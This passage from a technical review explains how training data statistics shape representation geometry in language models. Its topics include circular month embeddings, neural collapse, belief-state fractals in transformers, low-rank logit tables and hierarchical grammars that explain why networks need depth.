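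The second example has twelve contexts, and the next words are the names of the twelve months. Only month m or month m + 1 can follow context m, with January coming after December. S is then circulant, like the months' block of M*, so its singular vectors are again Fourier modes. A wave that completes k cycles a year has the values cos(a) and cos(a + θ) at two neighbouring months, where θ = 2πk/12. Their sum is 2 cos(θ/2) cos(a + θ/2), which is the same wave shifted by half a month and multiplied by 2 cos(πk/12). The singular values for k = 1 to 5 are therefore 1.93, 1.73, 1.41, 1.00 and 0.52. The singular value for k = 6 is zero, and centring removes the constant pattern, k = 0.

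The once-a-year pair puts the twelve contexts on a circle in calendar order, but it accounts for only 29% of the variance, compared with 26% for the next pair. In the illustration for word embeddings, the circle had about three times the variance of the next pair. Neighbouring contexts here share one possible next word and other contexts share none, so the table doesn't distinguish contexts two months apart from contexts six months apart. Wider support sets increase the once-a-year pair's share of the variance, which would be 61% if any of six consecutive months could follow each context.

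These percentages come from the centred support matrix, which is only an approximation here because this example fails the equality test. The problem that defines L_mm is convex and doesn't change when the calendar is rotated, so it has a circulant solution. That solution has the same waves, though their sizes may differ.

Behnia and Thrampoulidis (2026) analysed similar rings of items in *How Cross-Entropy Shapes Representation Geometry*. If each item has separate vectors as a context and as a next word, the vectors grow without limit and occupy more dimensions the longer the ring is. If one vector serves both purposes, training ends in a finite two-dimensional arrangement that recovers the ring. Real transformers may show neither outcome. In *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?* (2026), transformers memorized rings and chains perfectly, but distances between their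 vectors had almost no correlation with distances along the ring or chain.

### Tests on children's stories

Zhao and colleagues tested their predictions with small transformers. Most of their data came from TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories for children.

| Training data | Vocabulary | Distinct contexts | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made examples, five-token contexts | 30 | 16 | 4 layers, 128 dimensions |
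| Frequent five-word contexts from TinyStories | 104 | about 400 | 4 layers, 128 dimensions |
| 100 stories, six-token contexts | 128 | about 100,000 | 12 layers, 256 dimensions |

For the two smaller datasets, they compared the transformer's vectors with freely optimized ones, with the exact prediction from L_mm and with the centred support matrix. For each, they computed the cosines between all pairs of contexts and between all pairs of words. The tables of cosines looked alike, and a numerical measure of their similarity rose towards its maximum of 1 during training. For example, "Boy named Timmy. Timmy" and "kid called Lilly. She" had closely aligned vectors because similar words follow them. Verbs such as "go", "eat" and "sing" also had similar vectors, as did adjectives such as "clever" and "furry".

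For the 100 stories, they used only the centred support matrix because computing L_mm would have required too much computation. Contexts with identical sets of next tokens had closely aligned vectors, and contexts that shared no next tokens had weakly correlated ones.

This is a fairer test than the one on ChordBERT, because the prediction came entirely from the text. The conditions also suit the theory unusually well. Every model had more dimensions than its vocabulary had words, whereas the smallest version of GPT-2, an early large language model, has 768 dimensions for about 50,000 tokens. The transformers also trained until their loss was almost as low as the data allowed, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that current language models don't reach that point.

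Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, asked what the singular vectors mean. In one experiment, every sentence had the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]", with attributes such as "hunts in groups" and subjects such as "dog" and "tulip". The strongest singular vector of the centred support matrix separated animals from plants, and the next one separated mammals from other animals. A two-layer transformer learned these distinctions in roughly that order. It could distinguish animals from plants by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data) and learned narrower groups, such as organisms that live in water, between epochs 40 and 200.

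The derivation of this order assumes squared error, under which the time to learn a pattern is inversely proportional to its singular value. Word2vec follows the same rule, with eigenvalues in place of singular values. For cross-entropy, only experiments support the order.

They also built larger tables, with 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts of two to six tokens, from TinyStories and from Wikipedia articles. Individual singular vectors mostly had no clear meaning, but sorting words by their signs on the top five to seven vectors produced recognizable groups, including past-tense verbs, proper names and, in the Wikipedia data, months. Finding that months form a group is a much weaker result than finding that they form a circle. The table for GPT-2 would have been too large, so they computed the groups from the model's own vectors, which gives that test the same weakness as the one on ChordBERT.

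### When no context occurs twice

Contexts of five or six tokens recur often enough to have several recorded next words. A context of a thousand tokens almost never recurs, so its column in the support matrix almost always has a single 1, for the word that followed it.

For such a table, the same theory still predicts that two contexts with the same next word have the same vector, because their columns are identical. If there are K possible next words, all equally common, it predicts that the vectors of any two contexts with different next words have a cosine of −1/(K − 1). This arrangement is called neural collapse. Papyan, Han and Donoho described it in 2020 in image classifiers, where pictures of cars end up as far from pictures of trucks as from pictures of dogs. *Diagonalizing the Softmax* proves that training with cross-entropy reaches this arrangement in the unconstrained features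 model, at least from a special starting point.

Neural collapse would remove the cyclic order of the months from the representations. If the possible next words were the twelve months, contexts followed by January would have a cosine of −0.09 with contexts followed by February, and the same cosine with contexts followed by July. If the months were evenly spaced in order on a circle, the cosine would be 0.87 for January and February and −1 for January and July.

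The context matrix does not record which words each context contains. M* pools every occurrence of "ski" near "December", regardless of the other words in the sentence, and this pooling makes the circle of months robust. In the context matrix, "We went skiing in early" and "They always go skiing in late" are unrelated columns that can be similar only if they share next words. If each context occurs only once, they may share none. Moving from words to whole contexts therefore adds sensitivity to context but removes most of the overlap that produced the geometry.

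Language models nonetheless learn that contexts about skiing have something in common. This may be partly because the first few tokens of a document form short contexts, which do recur. Nobody knows whether that small share of the training data is enough to organize how the model represents longer contexts.

### Three languages with unique contexts

In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) used artificial languages in which no context repeats to study the problem. In the simplest language, each context has a unique identifier, a shade of red or blue, and a specific type of one of four shapes. The correct next word gives the basic color and shape, so "768 dark_red small_circle" is followed by "red_circle". There are 800 contexts and eight possible next words. In the support matrix, "red_circle" is no more similar to "red_square" than to "blue_star".

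They trained transformers with one to eight layers and 4 to 64 dimensions for 10,000 epochs, and compared the last layer's Gram matrix with two idealized ones. In the first, each entry is the number of attributes two contexts share. The second is the matrix neural collapse predicts, where each entry depends only on the two contexts' answers.

By epoch 30, the largest model's Gram matrix followed the shared attributes, and for some models the correlation with the attribute matrix came close to 1. That correlation then fell, while the correlation with neural collapse rose throughout training. Both patterns were stronger in larger models, so the early structure isn't a side effect of having too few dimensions. The structure also remained when the researchers excluded pairs of contexts with the same answer, so it can't be explained simply by contexts with shared attributes also sharing an answer.

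Their other languages are closer to natural ones. In one, sentences follow a fixed template, and the subject's class and the verb's class (ten of each) together determine the object's class. Some classes are much more common than others, as in real text. The vectors again followed the shared classes early on, then mostly lost that structure, although some similarities between different answers remained at the end.

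The last language has nested phrases, and a word's position in the tree, rather than in the sequence, determines whether it controls the answer. The structure took longer to appear for this language and never vanished completely. It stayed strongest in models with 8 or 16 dimensions.

An appendix reports the same measurements for every layer. Neural collapse was generally strongest in the layers near the output. In the colour-and-shape language, earlier and intermediate layers could keep the attribute structure even as the last layer lost it. In the other two languages, the upper layers often carried both kinds of structure at once. So a deep network doesn't have one geometry that a single table could predict, and neural collapse may be least accurate as a description of the middle layers, where researchers often look for circles and maps.

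### Why shared words matter first

Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis reproduce the rise and fall in a model with no attention and hardly any depth. The model adds up the vectors of the words in a context, rescales the sum to length 1, and multiplies it by a matrix to get the scores. They call it a spherical bag-of-words model because word order doesn't affect the scores and the rescaled vectors lie on a sphere.

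Their first theorem concerns a single step of training. Let m be the number of contexts per answer and let B be a table of which attributes each answer has, so that BᵀB counts the attributes that two answers share. If the starting scores are nearly uniform and the starting vectors have similar lengths and little alignment with the correct answers, the step changes the context vectors in proportion to

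C (I + m BᵀB)

with one column per answer, where C subtracts the mean of each column and I is the identity matrix. The identifiers contribute I and the attributes contribute m BᵀB.

In the colour-and-shape language, m is 100. The model treats all shades of red as one word, "red", which appears in 400 contexts and receives a push from all of them. "Circle" appears in 200 contexts, and an identifier appears in one. These word-level differences make the contrast between red and blue grow 401 times as fast as anything specific to one combination of colour and shape, and the contrasts between shapes grow 201 times as fast. The cosine between the resulting columns is 0.43 for two answers with the same colour, −0.14 for two with the same shape and −0.71 for two that share neither. Neural collapse would make all three cosines −0.14.

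In this step, each input word's vector moves in proportion to the centred counts of how often the word occurs with each answer. These pair counts shape the vectors even when every context is unique, because they are counted over the individual words inside the contexts. The unconstrained features model leaves those words out.

Their second theorem shows that if training reaches the lowest possible loss with the output matrix held fixed, the context vectors are in the arrangement that neural collapse predicts. This is possible because each context contains an identifier, a word that occurs nowhere else. Adjusting that word's vector can move the context anywhere without disturbing the others, so the model can reach any arrangement the unconstrained model can. The rescaling to length 1 is also necessary, since without it the attribute structure survives to the end of training. The theorems cover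 the first step and the final state, and the evidence for what happens in between comes from simulations.

Language models probably never reach that final state. These transformers saw every example 10,000 times, while a language model usually sees most of its training text once or a few times. An identifier that appears once can't help with any later example, so a model trained in a single pass would gain much less from memorizing it. That makes the early, structured phase the more plausible model of real training. But Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis did not test training on fresh data, which they list as an open question.

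### A circle that weight decay favours

In *Beyond Neural Collapse*, Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained a small attention-free network to add two numbers modulo 97, as on a clock with 97 hours. Neural collapse predicts that the 97 answers will spread over 96 dimensions, but the input embeddings and the output weights both formed circles in two dimensions.

They explain this by comparing the cross-entropy and weight decay penalty of the two arrangements. For vectors of length 1 and K equally common answers, the circle separates the answers less well than the collapsed arrangement, and its cross-entropy is higher by about log I₀(1/τ), where I₀ is a Bessel function and a smaller τ means more confident scores. At τ = 1 the difference is about 0.24, and it hardly changes as K grows. Weight decay, however, favors the circle. If the output matrix is a product of two matrices, weight decay on both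 penalizes the sum of the output matrix's singular values. When K is 97, this sum is √(2K) = 13.9 for the circle and √(K(K − 1)) = 96.5 for the collapsed arrangement. The circle has the lower total loss once the strength of weight decay exceeds 0.24 / (96.5 − 13.9), about 0.003, and this threshold falls roughly as 1/K.

The exact threshold deserves little weight. At τ = 1, even the collapsed arrangement gives the correct answer a probability of only about 3%, so the threshold applies to a network that has barely learned the task. If the scores are ten times as large, the same comparison puts the threshold near 0.03. The analysis also covers only two candidate arrangements and assumes equally common answers and a prime modulus.

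Ordinary weight decay on the output vectors penalizes their squared lengths, so the penalty is the same for both arrangements, which each consist of 97 vectors of length 1. The circle has a lower penalty only when the output matrix is a product of two matrices, meaning the network has an extra layer there. The unconstrained features model has no such layer, and weight decay also goes to zero in the limit that Zhao and colleagues study.

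The penalty doesn't determine the order of the answers either, because it is the same for every ordering of the 97 answers round the circle. The order comes from the inputs, since the positions of the two numbers have to combine into the position of their sum. Neighbours on the circle may differ by some fixed step other than 1, and Tan and colleagues relabelled the numbers before plotting them in order. This circle therefore reflects the arithmetic the network performs, and it would exist even if all pairs of numbers were equally common in training.

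### What free vectors leave out

The unconstrained features model makes the same prediction for a transformer, a recurrent network or any other design that is flexible enough. Zhao and colleagues present this as an advantage because it isolates the effect of the training objective. But the design matters in practice, since the transformer and the LSTM that Fu and colleagues trained on the same text arranged their number vectors very differently. Those were input embeddings, which the unconstrained features model leaves out. It includes only the vectors just before the output and the unembedding vectors, so it can't predict whether attention or MLPs preserve a circle in earlier layers.

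Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The next token might be a full stop, a comma or "and", and much the same tokens can follow the other eleven months. The twelve support sets are therefore nearly identical, so the theory predicts that the twelve vectors should almost coincide in the last layer, but Gemma's vectors for the months form a circle. This result needn't contradict the theory, because a transformer's intermediate vectors are also used at later positions, where attention may need information about which month the sentence mentioned. A table of immediate next words doesn't capture that information, though a table of contexts and whole continuations would.

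## Belief states about a hidden process

A table could have a row for every context and a column for every possible continuation, of any length, with each entry giving the probability of that continuation after that context. Nobody can fill in this table for English, but if a simple mechanism generates the text, a few numbers determine each context's entire row. Those numbers are coordinates for the context, so the table implies a geometry for contexts, as M* does for single words.

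The simplest such mechanism is a hidden Markov model. At each step it is in one of a fixed number of hidden states. It emits a token and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A reader who sees only the tokens can at best know the probability of each hidden state given the text so far, which is called a belief state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* that transformers trained to predict the next token learn to track belief states, and that the set of possible belief states should therefore appear as a shape in the residual stream.

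### One update with numbers

For each token x, let T(x) be a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, starting in state i, emits x and moves to state j. If b is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, the belief after seeing x is

b′ = b T(x) / (b T(x) 1)

where 1 is a column of ones. This is Bayes' rule. The numerator gives the joint probability of the token and each new state, and the denominator is the total probability of the token.

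The main example in the 2024 paper is Mess3, a process with three states and the tokens A, B and C. It stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the new state's own letter with probability 0.85 and each of the other letters with probability 0.075. Multiplying these probabilities gives T(A):

| From | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
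|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.765 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 |
| State 2 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 |
| State 3 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 |

Before any text, the belief is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If the first letter is A, b T(A) is (0.283, 0.025, 0.025), and dividing by its sum, 1/3, gives the new belief, (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If B comes next, b T(B) is (0.058, 0.097, 0.009). Its sum, 0.163, is the probability of B after A, and dividing by it gives (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). The same letters in the opposite order give (0.593, 0.355, 0.052), so belief states depend on the order of the letters.

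A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each letter maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy that extends towards that letter's corner. The next letter does the same to the copy, and so on, so the beliefs a reader can reach form a fractal, with small copies of the pattern inside larger ones.

### The fractal in the residual stream

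Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers, one attention head per layer and a 64-dimensional residual stream on ten-letter sequences from Mess3. They then ran every possible sequence through it and recorded the last layer's vector at each position. They used linear regression to find the map that best turns those 64 numbers into the three probabilities of the correct belief. When they plotted the mapped vectors, the fractal appeared. The mean squared error between the mapped vectors and the correct beliefs was about 0.0004.

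A map with 64 inputs might be flexible enough to produce almost any shape, so the researchers tested for this. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which sequence, the best-fitting map sent every sequence to the centre of the triangle. A map fitted to 20% of the data worked about as well on the other 80%. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, so it isn't a product of the architecture alone.

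Mess3 is nonetheless a fairly easy test. The probability that the next letter is A equals 0.114 + 0.659 × (the belief in state 1), and the same formula relates the other two letters to the other two states. The output of a network that predicts the next letter well must therefore contain nearly the whole belief, at least on a logarithmic scale. The last layer could show the fractal even if the network represented nothing beyond the next letter.

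A second process separates these possibilities. Random-Random-XOR emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and starts again. It has five hidden states and 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. An observer of the sequence still has to distinguish these belief states because they lead to different predictions later. The distances between the transformer's representations of these beliefs closely followed the distances between the true belief states (R² of 0.95), but followed the distances between next-bit predictions much less closely (R² of 0.31).

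However, this geometry appeared only when Shai and colleagues concatenated the vectors from all layers, not in any single layer. They argue that a network can discard a distinction before the last layer once it no longer affects the next prediction. This is a reasonable explanation, but concatenating the layers also gives the regression several times as many inputs, and the cross-validation they report is for Mess3. If real language models also spread their belief states over several layers, plotting one layer, as Karkada and colleagues did for Gemma, may show only part of the geometry.

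### What one layer of attention can compute

The update rule is recursive, so computing the belief after ten letters requires the belief after nine. But an attention head works on all positions in parallel, and in the first layer the vector it takes from each position depends only on the token there and its place in the sequence. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, derived the geometry that should result from this constraint.

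Their formula starts from π, the belief before any text, and adds the change that each token would have caused if it had been the only one:

r = π + Σₙ (b(zₙ) Tⁿ − π)

zₙ is the token n places back, with n = 0 for the current one, and b(z) is the belief after seeing z alone. T is the sum of the tables T(x), so it moves a belief one step forward when the reader doesn't know which token came out. In Mess3, each step back multiplies a token's contribution by 1 − 3x, where x is now the probability of moving to a particular other state.

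One of the versions of Mess3 that they tested has x = 0.15 and gives a state's own letter a probability of α = 0.6. Bayes' rule and the constrained formula then give these probabilities for state 1:

| Letters so far | Bayes' rule | Constrained formula |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A, B | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| A, A, A, A | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| A repeated without end | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The formula overshoots because it counts every A in full, even after earlier As have made state 1 likely. Its output isn't always a valid probability. With the settings of the 2024 experiment (x = 0.05 and α = 0.85), it gives state 1 a value of 1.98 after four As in a row.

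To test the formula, Piotrowski and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on many versions of Mess3 and examined the residual stream between the attention heads and the MLP. They found a fractal there too, but it differed from the belief states and resembled the constrained formula. After the MLP, the vectors had the geometry of the correct beliefs. The comparison of the shapes is mostly visual, but the theory also makes more specific predictions about the head itself:

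- Attention should fall by the factor 1 − 3x with each step back, whatever the tokens are. For x = 0.15 it should therefore be multiplied by 0.55 each time, and the measured weights follow this closely.
- The vectors that the head adds should point towards the three corners of a triangle, one for each letter, and they do.
- If x is above 1/3, the factor is negative and a token's influence changes sign at every step. At x = 0.5, for example, the process never stays where it is, so an A one step back is evidence against state 1. Attention weights can't be negative, so one head should not be enough. Transformers with one head did learn a distorted geometry and predicted worse, while those with two heads used one for the positive contributions and the other for the negative ones.

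The token embeddings at the first two positions had the opposite sign from the prediction, and Piotrowski and colleagues don't know why. The predicted shape fits best for α between 0.2 and 0.6, a range around 1/3, where tokens carry no information about the state. The formula therefore works best when each token is weak evidence, and the mismatch gradually grows as the evidence gets stronger. The belief triangle has only two dimensions, but at x = 0.15 and α = 0.6 the first two principal components account for 89% of the variance after attention and 77% after the MLP. A third component brings both to about 98%, and the triangle doesn't explain what that component represents.

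According to the theory, the MLP in this small network changes the predicted shape considerably, turning the constrained geometry into the correct one. Nobody has a formula for that step, and the formula for attention applies only to the first layer, and only if that layer has few heads.

### Pair counts as one-word beliefs

The same transition tables also determine the word counts behind M*. The probability that token i occurs and token j follows n steps later is

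Pₙ(i, j) = π T(i) Tⁿ⁻¹ T(j) 1

A pair count ignores which tokens fall between the two words, so each of those tokens contributes a factor of T. Dividing by the probability of i gives b(i) Tⁿ⁻¹ T(j) 1, the probability that a reader who has seen only i would assign to j appearing n positions later. M* pools these predictions over all distances in its window and over both directions. It retains information that single words give about the hidden state, but a belief state also includes information that words give only in combination.

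In Mess3, every letter has the same relation to the other two, so M* is a 3 × 3 circulant table and the word embeddings are three points at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The belief states of the same process form a fractal inside a triangle. In Random-Random-XOR, any two bits are statistically independent, so every entry of M* is zero and word embeddings can't capture any of the process's structure. But a reader who tracks belief states can eventually predict every third bit with certainty.

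Pair counts also explain what the attention head in the last experiment computes. The constrained formula contains only one-word beliefs, carried forward by powers of T. If a linear map turns the formula's result into a prediction for the next token, the predicted probability of token j is j's overall frequency plus, for each earlier token, how much that token, at its distance, raises or lowers the chance of j. Each of these amounts is a pair count for one distance. So in this network, attention builds the geometry that can be derived from pair counts, and the MLP adds the effect of combinations of tokens.

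The seasonal model of Karkada and colleagues fits the same scheme, with the time of year as a hidden state that doesn't change within a passage. After the single word i, the belief about the time of year is the uniform distribution multiplied by that word's seasonal factor, 1 + g(t − t_i). Averaging the product of two words' factors over the year gives the model's co-occurrence ratio, 1 + K(t_i − t_j), so the word embeddings and the one-word beliefs form the same circle.

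A passage that mentions skiing, Christmas and short days gives a sharper belief about the time of year than any of those words alone, and a passage with no seasonal words leaves the belief at the centre of the circle. The belief state after "May" can also depend on whether the word follows "the month of" or "she", provided that the process's hidden states distinguish dates from verbs. Experiments could test these predictions on ordinary sentences.

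### Many hidden processes at once

Real text depends on the season, the topic, the grammar of the sentence and much else. Five independent processes with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 combined states, so a belief about all of them varies in 242 dimensions. But if the processes remain independent once the reader has seen the tokens, the combined probabilities are products of the separate ones. A network can then store five separate beliefs with two dimensions each, ten dimensions in total, without losing information.

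Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested which of these a transformer learns. They ran three copies of Mess3 and two of a process called Bloch Walk in parallel. Bloch Walk has no finite hidden Markov model, but it can be described by a vector of three numbers with the same kind of update rule. Each combination of five outputs became one of 432 tokens, with nothing to indicate its parts. After training, 11 dimensions held 95% of the variance in the residual stream, whereas a representation of the combined states would have needed 135. The five beliefs lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces. The result was similar in a model with 480 dimensions, more than enough for all 242 dimensions of the combined representation.

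The token embeddings already had part of this structure, with about 12 significant dimensions and tokens grouped by their hidden parts. A theory of pair counts should work best at this stage. The result resembles one in the appendix to Karkada and colleagues' paper, where season and gender have separate eigenvectors if they act independently.

Shai and colleagues then replaced a fraction of the tokens with random ones. The reader can't tell which tokens are noise, so beliefs about the five processes become correlated, and storing them separately loses information. At every noise level, from none to half of all tokens, the transformers compressed their representations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. At higher noise levels, the representations later expanded into more dimensions and the predictions improved. Simple recurrent networks also used far fewer dimensions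 than the combined representation requires, though the larger ones used more than the transformers did.

In all these experiments, a researcher can read beliefs from the vectors, but the network might not use them. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, tested whether it does, using two processes that each take the other's output as input. A linear map recovered the belief about each process almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992). They then replaced the belief about one process with a belief from a different sequence. This moved the network's prediction about 98% of the way to the one Bayes' rule gives for the altered beliefs, so the geometry affects the output for this pair of processes. The intervention did not work for every process they tried, and merging several output symbols into one can destroy the separation into parts.

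If language models also represent independent parts of the hidden process separately, a clean circle of months is less surprising, because the belief about the season could have a few dimensions of its own, whatever else the model represents.

### Contexts and continuations in real models

The experiments above start from transition tables that the researchers chose. The table of contexts and continuations needs no such knowledge. For a hidden Markov model, the probability of a continuation f after a context h is

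P(f | h) = b(h) T(f) 1

where T(f) is the product of the tables for the tokens in f. Each entry is the inner product of the belief b(h) and a vector that depends only on the continuation. So the rank of the table (the number of independent patterns among its rows) is at most the number of hidden states, and factorizing the table recovers the beliefs up to a linear map, if the model has no redundant states. This is the same role that M* plays for word embeddings. The context-by-next-word matrix covers only continuations of length one.

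In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) measured a version of this table in OLMo, Llama and Gemma models and in Mamba, which is not a transformer. They took up to 10,000 contexts and 10,000 continuations from sources such as Wikipedia, appended each continuation to each context, and recorded the model's scores for the next token. Each score is a token's log probability minus the average log probability over the vocabulary.

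The rows reflect the meaning of their contexts. For a passage about an airstrip in Nigeria, the context with the most similar row was about a Canadian military base that became an airport. Different trained models, including Mamba, also shared many of the linear relations between contexts, far more than chance would produce.

The singular values of the table fell off as a power of their position in the list, with an exponent of 0.536 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo. If the exponent is above 1/2, then for any given accuracy some fixed rank is enough, however large the table grows, whereas below 1/2 the required rank grows in proportion to the table. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo had an exponent of 0.374 before training, so the structure comes from learning. The limited width of the residual stream doesn't explain it either. That width limits the rank of the table of next-token scores, but splitting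 each text into a context and a continuation rearranges those scores into a table whose rank could be exponentially larger.

Still, "low rank" is a generous description, because the exponent is only slightly above the threshold and, as Golowich and colleagues note, tends to drop slightly as the sample grows. In a second study of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) found that the average error falls roughly as the rank to the power −0.1. Raising the rank from 5 to 500 therefore reduces the error by only about 37%, since a few patterns matter most but very many weaker ones also contribute.

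Using logarithms matters even more for the theory of belief states, because the bound for hidden Markov models applies to the probabilities themselves. Golowich and colleagues report that a language model's matrix of probabilities is not close to low rank. Two randomly chosen contexts share almost no long continuations, so their rows barely overlap and each new context adds an independent row. The same lack of overlap left the context-by-next-word matrix without structure when no context occurred twice. A hidden Markov model of English would therefore need a very large number of states.

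One possible reason the logarithms behave better is that text involves separate hidden processes. If the processes are independent, their probabilities multiply, and the rank of the combined table can be as large as the product of the separate tables' ranks. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the rank of the combined log table is at most the sum of the separate log tables' ranks. This argument is only suggestive, because the parts of real text are not fully independent and taking logarithms can raise the rank of each part.

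Golowich and colleagues also prove that a model's score table has rank d exactly when a vector of d numbers can generate the model's text as follows. Each token multiplies the vector by a matrix that depends on the token and its position, and softmax turns a linear function of the vector into the next-token probabilities. This resembles belief updating, with softmax in place of the division that makes probabilities add up to 1. But the vector's entries aren't the probabilities of hidden states, so the earlier experiments' findings about triangles and fractals don't apply to it.

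### The unknown process behind language

The main obstacle to using belief states as a theory of deep networks is that nobody knows the hidden process of natural language. Any source of text has a hidden Markov model if the number of states can be infinite, so assuming that one exists rules nothing out. Karkada and colleagues could predict a circle after counting words in Wikipedia, but a prediction from belief states requires specifying the states and transitions first. Shai and colleagues suggested in 2024 that their framework might explain why language models place the days of the week on a circle, but they left this to future work.

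They also expect that the belief states of natural language have more dimensions than any residual stream. A language model would then have to compress them, and the theory doesn't yet predict which distinctions would be lost. Separating independent parts is one way to compress them, but it helps only to the extent that the text has such parts.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines belief states without referring to hidden states. In its definition, a belief state is any function of the text so far that predicts the future as well as the full text does. This definition applies to English without assuming anything about how people produce it. However, it specifies only what information a belief state's vector contains, and many arrangements of points contain the same information. For example, one could move the months from a circle to arbitrary distinct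 positions and still recover each month. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves Random-Random-XOR perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. The linear geometry in trained networks must therefore come partly from how they learn, which the theory of optimal prediction doesn't cover.

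## Models of data in which extra layers are needed

None of the theories so far explains why a network would need many layers. Word2vec doesn't have them, the unconstrained features model leaves them out, and the formula for belief states covers only the first layer of attention. Two other theories give depth a definite role. In the first, text consists of phrases within phrases, and the network recovers the levels one after another. In the second, every layer makes the same kind of correction to a vector that is already roughly right.

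### A grammar with random rules

Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, studied artificial languages generated by a random hierarchy model. Each sentence starts as one hidden symbol at the top of a tree. A rule replaces that symbol with s symbols from the level below, further rules replace each of those, and after L rounds the sentence consists of s^L tokens. Each level has v possible symbols, and each hidden symbol has m equally likely rules. The rules are random, except that no two symbols can produce the same sequence of s symbols. The network has to predict the last token from all the others.

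The replacement for M* is a table with a row for each span (a group of s neighbouring tokens with one parent) and a column for each value of a token outside the span:

C(span, token) = P(span and token) − P(span) P(token)

Once the hidden symbol is fixed, the choice among its m spellings is random and affects nothing outside the span, so all m spellings have identical rows. A learner that never sees the hidden symbols can still find them by grouping spans with equal rows. It can then replace each span with its group's label, which leaves a shorter sequence with the same kind of structure, and repeat the procedure one level up.

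In real text, some spellings would be more common than others, so their rows in this table would be proportional rather than equal. Normalizing the table as in M* would remove this difference, because each entry would then depend only on how much a span raises or lowers the probability of the outside token. Short spans also recur in text, unlike complete contexts, so this table avoids the main weakness of the context-by-next-word matrix.

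### Two levels worked by hand

Take a language whose sentences have four letters and a final mark, "!" or "?". The top symbol is X or Y with equal probability, and all the rules for a symbol are equally likely:

- X becomes PP, PQ or QP
- Y becomes RR, RQ or QR
- P becomes "ab" or "bc"
- Q becomes "ba" or "cc"
- R becomes "cb" or "aa"

The mark is "!" with probability 0.9 after X and 0.1 after Y. For example, X can become PQ and then "abcc", which is usually followed by "!". The mark stands in for the distant token, which in the full model would belong to another branch of the tree.

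A learner first counts how often "!" follows each opening pair of letters:

| Opening pair | Probability of "!" | Hidden symbol |
|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.9 | P |
| bc | 0.9 | P |
| ba | 0.5 | Q |
| cc | 0.5 | Q |
| cb | 0.1 | R |
| aa | 0.1 | R |

The pairs "ab" and "bc" have no letter in common at either position, but their equal rates put them in one group. Single letters would not be enough, because an opening "a" begins one spelling of P and one of R, so "!" follows it half the time, as chance predicts. This table already depends on three tokens at once, but M* records only pairs.

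The learner now rewrites "abcc!" as "PQ!" and counts again. The mark "!" follows PP, PQ and QP 90% of the time and RR, RQ and QR 10% of the time, so these pairs form two groups, X and Y. An opening Q by itself carried no information about the mark, but the symbol after it shows which group the pair belongs to.

Depth helps because the second count uses the output of the first. The first step is also nonlinear. Suppose a score is the sum of one number for each letter, depending on the letter's position. If the score is the same for both spellings of each symbol, it must also be the same for Q and R. Cagnetta and Wyart give a similar reason why a network can ignore the choice of spelling only after a nonlinear layer.

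### How much data each level needs

Correlations weaken with distance along the tree, and a finite training set measures them with an error proportional to one over the square root of its size. To recover hidden symbols ℓ levels above the tokens, a learner needs about

P_ℓ = v m^(2ℓ+1) / (1 − m/v^(s−1))

examples. Each further level multiplies the requirement by m², since it adds a choice among m rules on the path to the span and another on the path to the predicted token. The number of levels a learner can recover therefore grows only as the logarithm of the number of examples. With v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2, the formula gives the following requirements, next to the number of strings that a learner would have to observe if it simply counted whole contexts:

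| Hidden level recovered | Preceding tokens the learner can then use | Examples needed | Strings to count without hidden symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 22,000 | 16,000 |
| 2 | 7 | 1.4 million | 67 million |
| 3 | 15 | 89 million | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |

Hidden symbols bring no saving at the first level and an enormous one by the third.

Cagnetta and Wyart trained three-layer transformers on grammars with three levels. The loss fell in steps, roughly at the predicted training-set sizes, and the later steps disappeared when they shortened the context. They also tested four-layer convolutional networks, in which each unit takes input from only a small group of neighbouring units in the layer below. They changed either a hidden symbol or only its spelling, and measured how much the vectors moved. Around each predicted threshold, changing the spelling stopped moving the relevant vectors, but changing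 the symbol still moved them.

*Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result in the last layer of four-layer transformers that had attention but no MLPs. The vectors became sensitive to deeper hidden symbols one level at a time, and after each transition they became insensitive to the spelling again. These are contextual representations, and a table of counts predicts which of them should coincide.

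Architecture matters here, unlike in the unconstrained features model. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, so a rule learned near the end of the sentence also works at the beginning. Each further level therefore requires m times as much data instead of m² times, and the measured learning curves agree with this. Networks with the same local connections but separate weights at each position lost most of the advantage after the first two steps.

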